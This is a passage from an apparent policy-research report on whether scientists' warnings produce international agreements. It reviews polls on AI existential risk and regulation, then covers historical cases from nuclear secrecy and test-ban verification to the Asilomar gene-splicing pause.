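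Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, though the third experiment's ten-point version of the question gave a less reliable result. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

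Researchers who warn of a future catastrophe therefore probably distract people little from other concerns. But these participants, recruited from an online panel in 2024, read headlines rather than a statement by named scientists. Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Agreement with a warning doesn't necessarily lead to action. In May 2023, AI scientists and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that this statement and other prominent warnings increased public interest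 in AI regulation. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is a problem for anyone seeking an international agreement, because a country can protect its workers and children largely through its own laws but most needs other countries' help to reduce existential risk.

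By the autumn of 2026, most Americans favoured caution. In an October poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

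The alerts of that summer cannot explain all of this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) had already reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The pollsters asked different questions, so their results cannot show how much opinion changed between the polls.

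The wording of a question can change the answer considerably. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority favored oversight every time, but supporters of oversight could cite the highest figure and opponents the lowest.

### Support for agreements with a rival

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence on whether people want international rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and education. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation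 first, gave responsibility to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred international to national rules, but this preference was about a quarter as large. It was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

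The preference for international rules came from the five countries that matter less to an AI race. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation, but Chinese participants' preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant. An alert that increased public concern in both countries might therefore lead to stricter domestic laws without creating demand for a treaty.

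In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, participants who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines can raise perceived risk, but the two findings together do not show that warnings produce support for safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's perception of risk, and people who worry about AI may differ from others in many ways. The preference for international rules was strongest among people who already favoured global cooperation even if it reduced national sovereignty, and a technical warning may not affect that attitude.

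Lundgren and Tallberg also compared most participants with an elite group of highly educated people who had high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. The elite group favoured safety less strongly. Senior officials are probably more like this group than like the average citizen, so polls of the public may overstate how receptive governments are.

Distrust is another obstacle. In parallel surveys in the United States and China, people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Support for "international" rules might fall if the proposals named Beijing or Washington as the other party.

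American polls that mention China have found support for both AI regulation and AI leadership. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority of whom preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a representative sample of 2,000, found that most Americans considered it important to lead the world in AI. The two results are compatible because only the April survey made people choose between regulation and leadership. In RAND's October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with slightly under half who said the same of competing with China.

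People who want to build support for an agreement should probably present this choice openly to the public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* similarly concluded from an earlier survey experiment that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. But a voter who would accept losing a lead might still reject a treaty that China could secretly break.

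### What AI researchers agree on

In Haas's theory, experts gain influence when they share beliefs about cause and effect. AI researchers share some of these beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific concepts in AI safety. The sample is too small to establish how common each view is, but this kind of disagreement lets a minister choose an adviser whose views suit the minister.

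Experts also differ on which dangers are most urgent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and the centralisation of power (23.5%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the experts shared some priorities. Still, nearly three quarters of them left the leading risk out of their top three. An alert about one danger may therefore compete with other experts' alerts about different ones.

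People can worry about AI without supporting a halt. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI that might have experiences of its own. Two thirds of the researchers opposed government bans on such systems, compared with 41% of the public. Researchers were evenly divided on immediate regulation, while 66% of the public supported it. The topic is narrow, and researchers might answer differently about AI that could escape human control. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who chose to sign, as representative of their profession.

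A survey of AI experts in both the United States and China would be more informative. Finke proposes asking them what they see as the main risks and the most promising ways to deal with each. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey might also reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts. The survey would be more useful if it included a question on whether the experts believe the other country would keep an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

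## Historical cases: nuclear scientists from 1939 to the test bans

Nuclear scientists left many letters, cables and minutes that show who heard a warning and how they responded. These records span the period from the scientists' first attempts to keep fission research secret in 1939 to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments signed in 1996.

### Withholding fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei if each particle that struck a nucleus made it emit two more. He feared the consequences from the start, as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was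 too late. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

News of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when neutrons hit them, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, wanted physicists to keep their fission work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

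A chain reaction was possible only if a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Besides Columbia, only Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was testing this. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear laboratory was probably working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

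By then German troops had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and his friends made a firmer proposal. In a telegram of 31 March, they suggested that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The journals' records would ensure that physicists who kept quiet still got credit for their discoveries. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work. The main gap was that France had not agreed.

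Joliot cabled that he would publish. His group had several reasons to refuse the pact. They thought that a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was much closer, and that they might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power if others published first. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the same neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out.

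On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and three wrote to German ministries. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Scientists who told their own government about a dangerous technology could start a weapons programme as easily as restrain one.

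Szilard then turned to the American government, but its uranium committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a paper of his own on reactors. He persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. The physicist had not realised that his paper did so. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but agreed when a senior colleague asked.

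In June 1940 the *Physical Review* nevertheless published a paper on the first step towards plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a system to prevent such publications. Journal editors sent papers on fission to Breit's committee of physicists, who commented on them by post. The committee released harmless papers and let only a few scientists see the others. Authors could expect their work to be published eventually, with its original date. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, although no official took part. APS News (2024) describes a list of 18 papers that the editor of the *Physical Review* later proposed to print, including two on the discovery of plutonium.

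Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the Germans. One prominent physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easier to carry out, because Breit needed the agreement of editors and scientists in only one country and asked for it from within the National Academy of Sciences.

Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons may have been the most valuable secret. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's result could have corrected this error, and Weart says it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

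But the sudden absence of papers was also a clue to the American bomb project. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a later recollection that the lack of any American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. Flerov then noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced the censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

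Flerov's letter probably mattered less than espionage. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the letter alone would probably not have made a difference. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after hearing about German work as well, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

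Szilard's 1939 plan needed only one more laboratory to become a commitment among scientists in several countries. Scientists in one country carried out Breit's plan, which may have lowered the risk of a German bomb. Neither plan led to an agreement between governments.

### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

By 1945 the American government was enforcing secrecy itself, but many of its scientists doubted that secrecy could protect the country for long. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum of 11 June, predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Its seven signatories, including Szilard, worked in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

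The Franck Report of June 1945 urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and to seek international control of nuclear weapons. It argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, few countries would trust it to help abolish such weapons. If an agreement was unlikely, however, the report advised against even a demonstration and favored secrecy for as long as possible, because other countries would be more reluctant to join an arms race while they could only guess that a bomb would work.

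The government did not hold a demonstration. On 16 June, Fermi and three other physicists advising the War Department reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials thus had expert support for using the bomb, and on 6 August the United States dropped it on Hiroshima. The public could read the Franck Report only in 1946, after military censors had cut parts of it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of the cuts were purely political. One deleted sentence appears to express a fear that other nations would see the United States as a "nascent Germany".

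The scientists' forecast proved accurate when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows that Groves nevertheless had more influence on President Truman than the scientists did. He controlled access to secret information and could dismiss his critics as uninformed. A government can therefore disregard an accurate alert when an official disputes it and says that the full evidence is classified.

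The idea of international control got much further, largely because scientists helped write the policy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on the subject. The committee appointed consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, appeared that March.

The consultants believed that inspection alone would not work. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run all the mines and plants that produced material usable in bombs. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, whatever the mine was for. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons, although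 nobody can make such fuel. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to a new UN commission. Baruch changed the proposal before presenting it. Five days after his presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different proposal.

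| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | All mines and plants that produce material for bombs | Dangerous activities only; private firms could mine and refine uranium | None |
| Punishment for violations | Not specified | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not specified | No veto over punishment | Veto remains |
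| Order of steps | United States hands over its plants and bombs in stages | Survey of Soviet resources first, American disarmament last | Countries destroy all bombs within three months; controls follow |

The consultants had deliberately left out penalties because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on penalties and on removing the veto, which would have let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block them. This became the most prominent dispute, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was a threat of war, which other countries could make without a Security Council vote.

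The order of steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important. If the talks then collapsed, the Americans would keep their bombs and know more about Soviet mines. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault because it required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not building them.

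Ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

A better plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection, a month after the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. This suggests that a scientist influenced Soviet policy, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes the Soviet cables, notes that Stalin could have wanted a more convincing counterproposal without wanting an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given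 up the bomb.

Many American officials were hardly more eager for an agreement. They relied on the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, expected their monopoly to last, and preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. An agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as two rivals of equal military strength.

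Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Washington and Moscow never discussed the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and June 1946. He used to share Bohr's hope that an early approach to Stalin would lead to cooperation, but his research changed his mind. He now thinks Truman might have reduced some of the later mistrust by speaking frankly to Stalin in July 1945, but that Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

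The American and Soviet governments both officially considered international control, and it became American policy, but they never made a joint commitment to it. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957.

### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

American scientists could not easily take their case to Moscow. Szilard wanted to send Stalin his own proposals for ending the deadlock, but could not get permission under a 1799 law that restricts private diplomacy. He published them in a magazine as an open letter, "Letter to Stalin". Scientists from the two countries had little personal contact until the mid-1950s.

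On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from their results that the bomb had produced much more fallout than its basic design seemed to imply.

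Governments reacted to the accident before scientists had organised a campaign. Within five weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. But Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, lists the Bravo test among the American actions that made Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb more urgent.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. The eleven signatories included Rotblat, the American chemist Linus Pauling and Joliot, who had refused to keep fission secret in 1939. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The appeal to governments was too general to implement, but the signatories also asked scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them met in the Canadian village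 of Pugwash. Szilard attended, as did Skobeltsyn and two other Soviet scientists. The Pugwash conferences became the best-known example of Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries.

In May 1957 Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a version signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The signatories argued that fallout was already causing harm and that a test ban could be a first step towards disarmament.

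They estimated the harm by multiplying a small individual risk by the world's population. If fallout gave each person an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying of cancer, no doctor could detect the effect in a single town, but it would mean 30,000 deaths among the three billion people then alive. Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, and other supporters of testing replied that the risk to each person was tiny compared with everyday risks, and that very small doses might do no harm at all. The two sides agreed on much of the data but disagreed about whether radiation had a safe threshold, and about whether to judge a small risk by its effect on one person or on everyone.

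Measurements made the danger of fallout harder to dismiss. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass to milk and then into children's bones. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium-90 had increased in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. A United Nations committee with American and Soviet members had concluded in 1958 that even the smallest doses of radiation might cause genetic damage.

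Fallout was in some ways an easier danger to act on than the tipping points in Barrett's model. Every test avoided meant less fallout, so countries did not need to agree on where a catastrophe would begin. A country that stopped testing also kept some of the benefit, because fallout from its tests reached its own children too.

But the evidence did not produce a treaty by itself. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to war, and nine months later they agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a sequence that makes the crisis look decisive.

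Yet the main terms of the 1963 treaty predated the Cuban missile crisis. President Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, American and British diplomats proposed a ban much like the treaty's, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

The crisis therefore helps to explain why Khrushchev accepted the offer in 1963, but not its terms. The breakdown of his alliance with China, which wanted its own bomb, probably also made him more willing to deal with Washington. Fear of war led the two governments to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline that June, but it gave them no particular reason to ban explosions in the air while allowing them underground, whereas concern about fallout did. The treaty's preamble refers to ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive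 substances". In a speech the day after negotiators agreed on the text, President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia and said this was "not a statistical issue".

Scientists were only partly responsible for the concern about fallout, because the sick fishermen had alarmed the world before the scientists' campaign began. The scientists explained what had happened, showed that the contamination had reached children in other countries, and proposed a remedy. The crisis later gave two governments a reason to adopt part of that remedy.

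The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Properly sealed underground tests therefore remained legal, and they satisfied a public worried mainly about fallout. But weapon designers could learn much of what they needed from these tests. In return for supporting the treaty, American military leaders asked for an extensive programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories, and Kennedy agreed. The two superpowers then carried out more than a thousand underground tests, which helped them develop missiles carrying several warheads each.

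The campaign helped lower the risk from fallout, which is the highest level of effect, and, unusually, people could measure the change. Strontium-90 in milk peaked soon after the treaty and then fell, although France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. It may even have prolonged underground testing, because it removed the harm that had made ordinary people care about tests.

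### Seismology and hidden tests

Governments left underground tests out of the treaty mainly because they could not agree on how to detect them. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. A sealed underground explosion leaves little evidence except a tremor that can look like a small earthquake.

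In July 1958 scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a complete ban on nuclear tests could be policed. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Between 20 and 100 tremors of that size would remain unexplained each year, and inspectors might have to visit the sites. Eisenhower responded the day after the meeting ended by offering to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests for a year.

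But the experts had based their estimates for underground explosions largely on one small American test. In October 1958 the United States carried out more, and their seismic signals were weaker than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like five-kiloton explosions. American officials presented the new data in January 1959, and the Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. Then American physicists calculated that a country could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of as much as 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity. Other scientists doubted that anyone could secretly dig a large enough cavity.

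Both findings were honest science, but they damaged the negotiations. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, they widened the range of uncertainty just as governments were starting to rely on the earlier range. The Geneva experts could have reduced the damage by stating from the start how little data they had and how the network should change if later tests contradicted that data.

The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory. The United States at first wanted about 20, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union still offered three. Khrushchev believed that American officials had privately told his representatives that three would be enough, but the Americans denied saying so.

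Science could not settle how many inspections were enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose a country has 50 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them caused by secret tests, and inspectors visit some of the sites at random. Three visits would find at least one test about half the time, and seven visits about four times in five. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. Whether three visits were enough depended on how many tests a cheating country would need and how much it feared getting caught. For Khrushchev, more visits also meant more chances for NATO to spy, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

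Scientists tried to reduce the need for on-site inspections. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", that would record tremors without foreign staff. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet territory. The offer's timing and close resemblance to the proposal are good evidence that the scientists influenced it. But the two sides still disagreed over inspections, and the negotiators settled for a partial ban.

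Work on the technical problem continued without a treaty. In 1976, at Sweden's initiative, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, a committee of seismologists from East and West. The group designed a worldwide seismic network and practiced exchanging data, beginning with a large trial in 1984. It could keep working when relations between the superpowers were at their worst because it did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea.

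By then the two governments were arguing about a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought that it was misreading the signals. They estimate the yield of an explosion, *Y* kilotons, from its magnitude *m* on the seismic scale, using a formula such as

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

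The constant *a* depends on the local rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so *a* is higher there. If it is 0.3 higher and an analyst uses the Nevada figure, the estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 380 kilotons.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's nuclear test site. American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985, so at first the seismologists recorded earthquakes and background noise, which helped show how well the rock transmitted tremors. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch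 off their instruments during the explosions.

The project mattered more as a precedent than as a way of catching violations. American officials had argued for decades that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign monitors, but a private group now had monitors working near its most important test site. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions on site, and in 1990 the 1974 treaty came into force with new verification rules. The scientists probably made this easier, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also accepting inspections in other areas of arms control. A private group could hardly have got its instruments into Kazakhstan under his predecessors.

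The end of the Cold War did more than seismology to stop the tests. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. When formal negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, diplomats could draw on nearly two decades of work by the Group of Scientific Experts. The group's design became the core of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also allows on-site inspections.

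The experts' work was therefore put into practice, although the treaty has never come into force. Forty-four named countries must ratify it first. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The monitoring network operates anyway. When it was only partly built, it detected North Korea's October 2006 test of a bomb of less than one kiloton. North Korea has tested five more bombs since.

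## Historical cases: biologists' voluntary pauses on gene splicing and bird flu

In 1939 Szilard could not get physicists in four countries to hold back their fission papers. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and they did. Time's *Doomsday* compared the two appeals, but the biologists had an easier task because they wanted a delay of some months rather than secrecy and were not asking on the eve of a war.

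### From the Gordon Conference to Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new combination every time it divides.

In 1973 scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of gene splicing. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria, but other laboratories now wanted to try the same thing. They were asking his colleague Stanley Cohen for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. Berg recalled in Time that he "was really shocked".

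Berg and seven others met in April 1974 and drafted the letter that appeared that July. They worried about *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used for copying DNA. It also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene that got out of the laboratory might spread widely.

Besides the halt, Berg and the other signatories made two further requests in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH set up the committee in October 1974, and the meeting took place the following February. This close match is strong evidence that the letter caused both, particularly since there had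 been no accident that could have prompted them.

Many scientists protested against the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine, but they kept to it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that could often needed materials from people who had signed the letter. Cohen supplied plasmids on condition that recipients did not use them for the riskiest work. The signatories were also postponing experiments in their own field, so nobody could easily accuse them of holding back rivals. Everyone also knew a meeting would soon review the halt.

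About 150 scientists from several countries came to that meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that laboratories could be liable for an accident.

### Matching experiments to barriers

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

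| Level of risk | Main physical precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria |
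| High | Airlocks; showers; a change of clothes; treatment of air and waste | Adding drug resistance to a virulent human pathogen |

At the two upper levels, researchers also had to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that could not easily carry the new DNA into other organisms. Berg and colleagues expected these biological barriers to contribute more to safety than airlocks and filters, because a weakened bacterium that escapes will probably die.

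Physical and biological barriers multiply each other's effect. Under the guidelines that NIH later wrote, no more than one in 100 million cells of a safer strain could preserve the new DNA in natural conditions. If physical barriers let out one cell in a million, only one in 100 trillion would both escape and preserve the new DNA. This assumes that the barriers fail independently. A technician who picked up the wrong culture could defeat the biological barrier altogether.

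Asilomar narrowed the pause but did not end it. Researchers were still not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. They also had to wait for the safer bacteria, which many of them had expected within weeks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year to produce a strain that NIH would certify.

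Berg and colleagues called the grades interim and expected to revise them "upward or downward" with experience. They recommended annual workshops to review them, and hoped that countries would use similar barriers for similar hazards.

### How voluntary rules became binding

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that followed the Asilomar scheme and were stricter in several respects. They were not legally binding, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants. NIH (2026) still describes them as "a term and condition of award" for institutions it supports. In 1981 NIH took grants away from Martin Cline, a California physician who had given recombinant DNA to patients in Israel and Italy without approval. The funding rule could therefore apply to an American researcher's work abroad.

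The National Institutes of Health could not enforce its gene-splicing guidelines on companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover industry, but none became law, and companies promised to follow the guidelines voluntarily.

Britain came to regulate gene splicing regardless of who funded it. A British working party reported on the technique in January 1975, a month before the Asilomar conference. After a second report in 1976, the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included scientists, trade unionists and representatives of the public. From August 1978, regulations under workplace safety law required anyone planning gene-splicing experiments to notify the authorities.

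The British group later adopted a method devised by Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar. It estimated the risk of an experiment by multiplying three probabilities: that the organism would get into a person's body, that the new gene would work there, and that its product would do harm. If each was one in a thousand, the risk was one in a billion. An experiment that sounded alarming could qualify for modest containment if one of these probabilities was tiny.

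By this time the evidence was reassuring. In 1977 infection specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which biologists had been growing for more than fifty years, was most unlikely to cause an epidemic because it had lost the ability to settle in the human gut. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely do anything in a bacterium. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. The guidelines required them to do this in the highest containment.

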